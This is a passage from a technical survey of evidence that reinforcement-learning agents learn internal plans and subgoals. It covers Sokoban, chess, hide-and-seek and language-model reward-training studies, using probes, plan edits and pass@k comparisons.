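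The agent's plan is a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions, but probes for those actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even with 10,240 adjustable numbers.

### Searching from both ends

Decoding the map after every tick shows the plan growing. Routes extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several routes can grow in the same tick. Searching from both ends saves time because each search covers only part of the distance. Programmers usually build reinforcement learning agents to search forward only, but this agent learned a two-way search that suits Sokoban without anyone programming it in.

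Part of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual examples. In some, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later the plan sends one of them to a different target. In others, a route disappears from the map when the agent can't get behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues chose and interpreted these examples by eye, so the examples are suggestive but don't show how often such corrections happen.

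Bush and colleagues got firmer numbers from a test with corridors. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target earns a reward of 1 but permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push the box aside instead. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave its network more time to compute. It solved at least half the levels without extra steps when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. This is what one would expect if the agent plans a route backward from the far end, and the route conflicts with the quick push only once it reaches the mouth.

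The most direct Sokoban evidence on instrumental subgoal choice is that, given enough time to think, the agent passes up a rewarded subgoal because taking it would prevent it from reaching the final goal. Without that time, it often takes the quick reward. On a related set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none by default and the vast majority with extra thinking steps.

Extra time helps on ordinary levels too. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better over successive ticks. Guez and colleagues also found that a few forced pauses raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

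### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check that the map actually guides the agent, Bush and colleagues edited it by adding a probe's weights to the activity at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit wrote "never" along the short route and placed a single arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random probes, scaled to a similar size.

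| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random probes varied widely. At the third layer, the 27.8% has a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five probes, so some random edits diverted the agent quite often. The trained probes were much more consistent, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points in every layer.

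The edit marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent found the rest of the way itself. So the network treated the edit as part of a plan to complete, not as a command for a single move. Writing in the missing piece of the plan also let the agent solve corridor levels that otherwise required extra thinking time.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that copies with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time. Together, the probes, the development of the plans during training and the edits are strong evidence that this agent plans. The same procedure might help people monitor other agents.

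### Altered levels

Bush and colleagues then changed the levels in ways that the agent had never met in training, again reporting examples rather than success rates. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. It also planned workable routes with five or six boxes instead of four. When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to another route. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five published examples. Bush and colleagues suspect that it didn't change in the other two because the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

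Guez and colleagues measured success with extra boxes. With seven boxes, their agent's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on larger sets solved of theirs. Guez and colleagues attribute this to a large collection of levels acting as a natural curriculum.

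All of this is same-environment transfer, because the rules, actions and goal stayed the same. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a different kind of network that played Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan, a small maze game. They trained each agent from scratch on its own game, so the results show that planning can emerge more than once, but not that it carries over between games. The evidence for Mini PacMan comes only from probes, and it isn't clear exactly which concepts the agent uses to plan.

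Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the same shape as the board and its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, which fits a game where everything moves one square at a time.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC agent, with a larger penalty of 0.1 per step. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited plans on standard hard levels instead of specially built ones, the box moved in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have trapped a box. The figure rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when any of the three alternative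 directions works without trapping the box. The network may have been avoiding bad pushes, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out another possible reason for the failures, which is that they edited only one square and the rest of the stored plan contradicted the edit.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, though each step reduces its reward. The accuracy of its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, against 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the agent pause six times at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When it was retrained with a smaller penalty for doing nothing, it replaced many of its looping steps with waiting. The agent had learned to give itself more time to compute. No reward favoured this habit directly and the step penalty discouraged it, so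 training must have reinforced it because it led to better results later.

However, they couldn't find a stored value for each candidate plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced what the network does instead.

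Each of the 32 numbers stored for a square belongs to a *channel*, which is a map of one quantity over the whole board. With three layers there are 96 channels. In 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *path channels*, high values mark future moves, usually in one direction. The network's weights copy these marks from square to square. In a simplified form, if $h(x,y)$ is the strength of the plan to push a box right from square $(x,y)$, each round of computation does roughly this:

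$$h(x,y) \leftarrow h(x,y) + a\,h(x-1,y) + b\,h(x+1,y)$$

The term with $a$ extends a route forward from a box, and the term with $b$ extends one backward from a target. Other weights let a route turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

Walls produce negative values in the channels. The same copying weights then carry those values back along the route and erase it, which allows an alternative route to form. When the channels hold two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

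Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The share fell by 41.3% when they did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 non-path channels. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 helped the network hold longer routes together. It then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

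The copying also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. The network doesn't appear to compare the two routes' rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own reasoning. The network does plan in the sense used here, but it evaluates routes mostly by checking whether each is possible and whether it conflicts with another. Its weights encode the effects of moves under Sokoban's rules as shifts of one square, so there is little reason to expect the same machinery to work in a game with different rules.

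### Look-ahead in chess

A chess program can learn from whether it wins, draws or loses, without any reward for capturing a piece or protecting its king. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and examined the *policy network*, which looks at a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. The policy network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site.

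The study used puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because those are the most likely to require looking ahead. This left 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. In each, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player follows up with the third move, counting both sides' turns.

The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity at one square into the network's processing of the original position. If this lowers the probability of the correct first move, the square held information that the network needed. At the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect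 among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the best third move with 92% accuracy. So in these positions the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

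Jenner and colleagues' finding comes from selected puzzles, and they don't say that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection favoured sacrifices, where the player gives up a piece that the opponent then captures, and the results were weaker on other puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy for the seventh was low but still better than for an untrained network. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines of play, and that disturbing the squares of one line often leads it to choose another. The strength of all these effects depended heavily on the type of position.

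A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extracted the move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed normal look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Its later layers shift increasingly towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

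Leela's separate estimate of who will win even favoured the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles. A network can therefore contain a plan without acting on it, which is why Bush and colleagues' third condition matters.

### What search adds during training

Chess might seem to provide the clean case that Sokoban lacks, since only the result of the game counts. But Leela's policy network doesn't learn from the result directly. During training, an explicit tree search chooses each move, and it explores promising moves more often than others. As Sandmann and colleagues describe, the policy network learns to predict how often the search visited each move:

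$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives that move in position $s$. If a search makes 1,000 visits and spends 700 of them on a knight sacrifice, the network learns to give the sacrifice a probability of 0.7. Only the part of the network that estimates who will win trains on the final result. The search uses those estimates to select which moves to visit.

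This gets around much of the credit assignment problem. Under GRPO, every move in a won game would receive the same score. Leela's network gets a separate target for each position, from a planner that has already looked ahead. Training the network to predict that planner's choices in one pass strongly favors internal lookahead. The network still learned this mechanism without being shown how to look ahead, but this doesn't show that a policy gradient on wins and losses would have produced it.

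Neither the Sokoban result nor the chess result shows that an outcome-only reward can produce planning by itself. The Sokoban agent received rewards for placing boxes, though it had no built-in search. The chess network had no rewards for intermediate steps, but it learned from a planner that people had written.

The same limitation applies to research on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself with the same kind of search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that human games lack. It kept only those that another AI agent could learn and turned them into puzzles, which four of the world's top grandmasters studied. These results show that self-play can produce useful abstractions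 without rewarding them. But a network can represent a concept without choosing it as a subgoal. For example, it can detect that a king is exposed, and use this to judge who is winning, without planning to attack it.

### Tools in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The reward did not depend directly on how the teams used these objects. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if the seekers could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Rewards therefore came during the game, not only at the end, but neither team earned anything during an initial period that gave the hiders time to prepare.

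Play went through six phases. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to a shelter, and the hiders began to lock every box before building. Each new strategy made the opponents' task harder, so competition created a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

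Locking a ramp is an example of an unrewarded subgoal, because it hides nobody at the time and helps only by stopping the seekers from using the ramp later. The agents also changed their subgoals when the old ones stopped working, but they did so through long further training, not by replanning during a game. The evidence is purely behavioural, so the agents may have learned effective routines without predicting what their opponents would do.

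Baker and colleagues tested whether skills learned in hide-and-seek would help with other tasks, such as counting objects, locking boxes in a set order and building to a plan. The five tests used the same simulated world, and the agents received further training on each one. On three tests, the hide-and-seek agents did modestly better than both agents that had started from scratch and agents first trained on a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. On the other two, they did not outperform both groups. This is a weak result for agents that had learned to build shelters and lock up ramps. Because the agents were trained further, the tests measured how quickly they learned new tasks, not whether they could already do them.

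### The systems side by side

| System | Actual reward | Evidence of planning | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC agent in Sokoban | 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box placed, −1 for each box removed, and a small cost per step | Strong: probes read its plans, edits redirect them, and researchers have traced how the network builds them | New levels, extra boxes, changed walls and some larger boards, all within Sokoban |
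| Leela's policy network in chess | Win, draw or loss, but the policy learns from the results of a built-in search | Good in selected puzzles: future moves affect the present choice, though later layers can override it | Puzzles from outside its training games; no tests in other games |
| AlphaZero in chess | Win, draw or loss, also combined with a built-in search | Indirect: the network represents human and new chess concepts | None tested in these studies |
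| Hide-and-seek agents | 1 or −1 at each step after the preparation time, depending on whether the hiders are visible | Behaviour only: six phases of strategy, with unrewarded use of tools | Mixed: better than both comparison groups on three of five tests, after further training |

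## Whether final rewards create new planning skill in language models or select what is there

A language model starts reward training with a great deal of knowledge. Its pretraining text mentions that keys open doors and shows how people break proofs and programs into parts. When final rewards make such a model better at long tasks, researchers disagree about what has changed. Some argue that training makes the best of the pretrained model's existing behaviour more frequent, while others argue that it builds new combinations of skills.

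The two views are closer than they sound, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so no solution is strictly absent. Suppose a task takes 20 choices in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 90%, which is less than double, the model completes the task 12% of the time. The important questions are whether the pretrained model succeeds often enough for a final reward to teach it anything, and whether it then gets better at deciding what to do or only at doing it reliably.

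### Subgoals learned before any reward

These views are hard to test on an ordinary language model because outsiders rarely know exactly what its pretraining data contained. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* by training small networks from scratch on data they generated themselves. The networks learned to predict the actions of other agents in two simulated worlds. One was a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the other, the agent controlled the joints of a four-legged "ant" robot. Each task in both worlds was to visit certain colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the episode.

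In the grid, the colours formed four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair counted as a subgoal. The demonstrations covered 16 tasks of three pairs each, with no rewards, subgoal labels or task descriptions. But a network can predict an agent's next move better if it infers where the agent is heading, and this network had partly learned to do so. Probes of its middle layers identified the agent's current subgoal with about 50% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy wasn't possible, because the start of a path gives little sign of where it leads.

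The network could also act on a subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a controller for each subgoal $g$, a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activity $e$ in a middle layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

The test task chained six pairs, and none of the five transitions between pairs appeared in the demonstrations. Switching the controllers on by hand in the right order gave the network a high success rate without retraining.

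The next experiment tested whether a final reward could teach the order of subgoals. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. GRPO failed, even though it started from the pretrained network. When the network chose one move at a time, it completed the sequence only about once in a million attempts, so almost every group contained only failures. It repeated stretches of behaviour from the demonstrations and didn't try new orders of subgoals.

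Their alternative, *internal RL*, keeps the same final reward but changes what the agent chooses. A further network, the *metacontroller*, first learns to produce controllers without any labels. During this stage it sees a whole recorded episode, including the future. At each step it proposes a short code $\tilde{z}_t$ that specifies a controller, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the code takes effect:

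$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The current controller stays on when the switch is near 0, and the new one replaces it when the switch is near 1. The metacontroller is trained only to make the recorded actions more predictable, with a penalty on how much information its codes carry. After training, the switch moved close to 1 almost exactly when the demonstrator moved on to its next subgoal, although nobody had marked those moments.

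For reward training, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that takes the future as input with a policy that takes only the past, and trained only that policy. It picks a new code only when the switch opens, so it makes about six decisions in the grid task instead of up to 100. If each code led reliably to one of the four pairs, random choices would find the right order once in $4^6$, or 4,096, attempts. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, while none of the methods they compared it with succeeded within a million episodes.

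The failed variants help explain why the method worked. When the metacontroller had to pick a new code at every step, the agent started with a relatively high success rate but never improved. Nachum and colleagues had found that hierarchy helped their ant mainly by making rewards easier to find. Here finding rewards was not enough, and the agent also needed to divide the credit among fewer decisions. Training the metacontroller and the base network together also failed. In most settings the switch opened once at the start and never again, much as option-critic can end up using one option for the whole task. Useful subgoals appeared only when the base network first learned to predict actions and was then frozen.

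In this experiment, pretraining supplied the subgoals, and the final reward selected an order for them that the demonstrations didn't contain. But the demonstrators were already pursuing those subgoals, and the ant's demonstrator had itself learned with an extra reward for moving along the shortest path. The colours and walls moved in every episode, but the rewarded order stayed the same, so the policy could memorise it. The experiment doesn't test whether the policy would choose other subgoals for another final goal. The codes also steered imperfectly. Switching on "go to blue" partway through a route raised the ant's success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting is so controlled, and they leave larger models to future work.

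### Base models that overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence for reweighting comes from ordinary language models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on final rewards, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

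An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 63% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model nearly always solves all ten, while the trained model still solves only seven.

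A model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had answered 25 of the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

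This is good evidence that reward training on such problems mostly made existing solutions more frequent, but it doesn't show that such training can never do more. The base models could already solve most of these problems within a practical number of attempts, so the reward gave little incentive to find new solutions. Pass@k also counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them, so a model that got better at choosing intermediate steps could have the same curve as one that got better at arithmetic.

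### Why training can narrow a model's attempts

Yue and colleagues suggested that agents acting over several turns might escape this limit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that it depends on the environment. In simulated household tasks and shopping, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together during training. In text versions of Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, pass@8 tended to fall. The table gives success rates before and after reward training:

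| Model | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5% → 16.9% | 25.8% → 35.9% | 8.1% → 22.8% | 32.8% → 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3% → 25.6% | 47.3% → 34.0% | 17.2% → 22.1% | 49.2% → 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% → 31.4% | 35.9% → 35.5% | 6.9% → 7.6% | 26.9% → 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3% → 21.2% | 33.2% → 39.8% | 10.2% → 10.8% | 41.0% → 24.6% |

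After training, pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake. In Sokoban, it fell clearly for only one model and rose for two. In Sudoku, three of the models solved almost no puzzles before or after training, but pass@8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 11.3% to zero.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a poor understanding of the environment. A Sokoban board written as rows of symbols is so unfamiliar to the 1.5-billion-parameter model that it predicts the symbols far worse than random guessing would. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets raised the model's success after training from 25.6% to 52.7%. Before reward training, their full method, SPA, also trains the model to describe the current state and predict the next one, using its own earlier attempts corrected against the real environment. This raised success to 59.8% and pass@8 to 69.5%. In FrozenLake,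 coordinates raised success only from 22.1% to 27.6%, while this preliminary training brought it to 70.9%.

Predicting consequences is part of planning, so these gains are better evidence about planning than the fall in pass@8. But the model learned to predict from direct supervision, before any reward training. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned to form plans during reward training, though its network suited the game unusually well.

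Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, give a mathematical account of the narrowing. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where nodes are situations and an edge joins two nodes if one legal move leads from one to the other. The model receives a start and a target and writes out the nodes in between. In their analysis, the score it gives each possible next node depends only on the current node and the target.

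A model that imitates a fixed set of example paths learns how often each node came next for a given position and target. It doesn't learn to join a path from A to B with one from B to C if no example did so. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, failed paths contribute nothing to the plain policy gradient, so each update trains the model to imitate its own successful paths. But because the model keeps generating new paths, it may try A to B to C, and the reward then reinforces a combination that was missing from the examples. In this account, the model finds new plans through exploration, and the reward makes the ones that work more likely.

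The same process then makes the model lose alternative paths. Suppose two next nodes lead to the target equally well and the model picks each half the time. Every path earns a reward of 1, so the updates cancel on average, but each update makes the path just taken more likely. The probabilities therefore drift at random, and Wang and colleagues prove that the expected distance from an even choice never shrinks, even after the model reaches perfect accuracy. In their experiment with a one-layer network and a graph of 100 nodes, the model ended up producing a single path for each pair of start and target nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs declined as training continued. GRPO would stop this drift once every attempt in a group succeeded, because such a group gives no reward-driven update, but it can still reduce the variety of paths the model produces before then.

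A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves some variety. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the trained probability $q$ of a next node $k$ settles at zero or satisfies

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that the path through $k$ turns out valid. Two equally good nodes keep their original proportions. But suppose the starting model gives the only good node a probability of 1% and a useless one 99%. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the good node always leads to success, its probability rises only to about 7%. The penalty therefore helps when the starting model is already capable and holds it back when it is not.

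Wang and colleagues also analyse Q-learning, which trains the model's scores to predict future reward. With only a final reward, it fails completely. A language model can write down a node that no legal move reaches, and scores based on the current node and target can't record that the path is already invalid. All the candidates except the target itself end up with the same score. When each illegal move costs 1 and reaching the target earns 1, the score of a next node $k$, other than the target, becomes

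$$A(k) + R(k) - 1$$

where $A(k)$ is 1 if a legal move leads to $k$ and $R(k)$ is 1 if the target is reachable from $k$. Every good next node scores 1, so the model keeps several valid routes. The extra reward only enforces the rules of the graph. It doesn't mark any node as a useful waypoint, so the model still has to find those for itself.

### Composing skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Yue and colleagues with an experiment on combining skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or repeating it. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did. In reward training, the model saw only the names and an input, and it earned a reward if its final answer was right. The test used combinations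 of functions that it had not practised during reward training.

Practice on single functions hardly helped the model combine them. Accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Practice on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, about 30% on chains of three and 15% on chains of four. When Yuan and colleagues instead had the model imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs, it reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

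They then measured pass@k separately for each depth. On single functions and pairs, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on deeper chains it grew. For chains of five, the trained model led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Both findings can therefore hold, depending on how often the base model already succeeds. Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the composition. After training, none did, and most came from applying a single function wrongly.

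But the problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order. As with the chained arithmetic in *h1*, the model learns to carry a result from one step to the next without having to choose the steps. This is a new skill by a reasonable definition, but it is only part of planning.

Several studies agree that the reward has to depend on combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy on each, and found that the models usually still failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to mathematics problems by linking them so that the answer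 to one feeds into the next. Training on linked pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

One 2026 study did not reproduce the result. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic with relabelled numbers and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations or undo them from the end, and each method suits one type of problem. The model first learned one or both methods from examples of two to five steps, and then trained on final rewards with problems of six to nine steps. These are its success rates on the longer problems:

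| Methods in the examples | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, assigned at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one to use for each type of problem. The model that had seen only the forward method never developed the other, and stayed at about 11% on the problems that called for it. So the final reward taught the model to choose a method to suit the problem, but only from the methods shown in its examples.

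Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried problems made of several linked parts. Reward training extended the skill to problems of three to five parts only if the examples included two-part problems. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that the model had too few successes to learn from, because its reward training started with problems of at least three parts, while Yuan and colleagues started with pairs. But the models also differed in size, and Yuan and colleagues used about 50 times as many training problems, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

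### Shortcuts that the pretrained model almost never takes

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger support for new combinations in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small network from scratch on the rules of an artificial grammar, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it took. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another might shorten "bc" to "a". In reward training, the network received a long string and had to reduce it to the correct single letter. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps.

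The model had at most 256 tokens per attempt, and the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems didn't fit. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reward training, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a", which combines the two rules above. Merged steps became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered ordinary steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most merged steps repeated shortcuts the model had discovered earlier.

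Imitating successful attempts worked less well here too. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how GRPO treats failures. Suppose a group of $G$ attempts has $n$ successes, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. With GRPO's normalised scores, the net push on that feature is proportional to

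$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

GRPO reinforces a feature according to the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do, so it reinforced picking up the key in the locked room but not the pointless detour. Imitating the successes would have reinforced both. Wang and colleagues' graph analysis doesn't capture this difference, because failures in it get zero reward, which makes the plain policy gradient the same as imitating successes.

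The merged steps resemble options, although nothing in the network's design provides for them. Training on a single task did not reward hierarchical agents for forming reusable parts. Here the model trained on many problems that shared the same patterns, and the token limit made long solutions fail, so training favoured reusable shortcuts. But these shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organised the basic rules into sequences of reductions that the model could later compress.

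Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After GRPO training, the model could find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a pattern that training had never required. This is the clearest 2026 evidence that a final reward can teach a model to reliably use a procedure that was practically unavailable to it before. It bears less directly on subgoals, because a shortcut compresses steps the model already knows and doesn't require it to choose what to aim for.

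### Do planning tokens measure planning?

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that reward training improves planning itself in mathematical reasoning. They divide a model's output into *planning tokens*, which belong to strategic phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and *execution tokens*, which are all the rest. To find the strategic phrases, they collect sequences of three to five words from many correct solutions, group those with similar meanings, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. They reason that strategic phrases recur across problems, while calculations are specific to one.

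Wang and colleagues tracked execution tokens and planning phrases during training in eight models. At first the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. Later the variety of planning phrases grew, along with accuracy and solution length, while the variety of steps following a given phrase stayed about the same. They conclude that models first master execution and then improve by exploring strategies, although the first phase was short or absent in some of the stronger models.

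The token classes measure how a model words its reasoning, which isn't the same as planning. A stock phrase that introduces the final answer could pass the frequency test without guiding anything. A model can also write "let's consider the case" after its internal activity has settled what comes next, or announce a new approach and then repeat the old one. Wang and colleagues found that the curves looked the same after they removed 30% of the phrases at random, so the trend doesn't depend on a few phrases, but the phrases may still not stand for plans. Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plan and saw its behaviour change. The equivalent test here would be to replace a strategic phrase and see whether the model solves the problem differently.

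Two further results make the interpretation more plausible. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed attempts, and errors of strategy fell more than other errors during training. They also built a training method, HICRA, that changes the score $\hat{A}$ of each planning token:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{HICRA}} = \hat{A} + 0.2\,|\hat{A}|$$

Planning tokens thus get 20% more credit in a success and 20% less blame in a failure. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 68.5% on the 2024 AIME with GRPO and 73.1% with HICRA. But for Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA did slightly worse than GRPO on the same test (8.3% against 8.9%) and on Minerva (25.8% against 27.2%).

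If extra credit for these phrases often helps, they probably have some influence on the solution. But the extra credit also preserves phrases that GRPO would have suppressed, so part of the gain may come from more varied attempts rather than better strategy. So far, HICRA is mainly evidence about accuracy. A sharper test would give the same bonus to equally common phrases with no strategic meaning.

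### Choosing the intermediate result

Countdown, a number puzzle, comes closer to testing the choice of subgoals. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 99 from 95, 14 and 18. One solution is to subtract 14 from 18 to get 4, then add 4 to 95. The 4 is not in the problem and is worth making only because of the target, since reaching 109 from the same numbers would require different steps.

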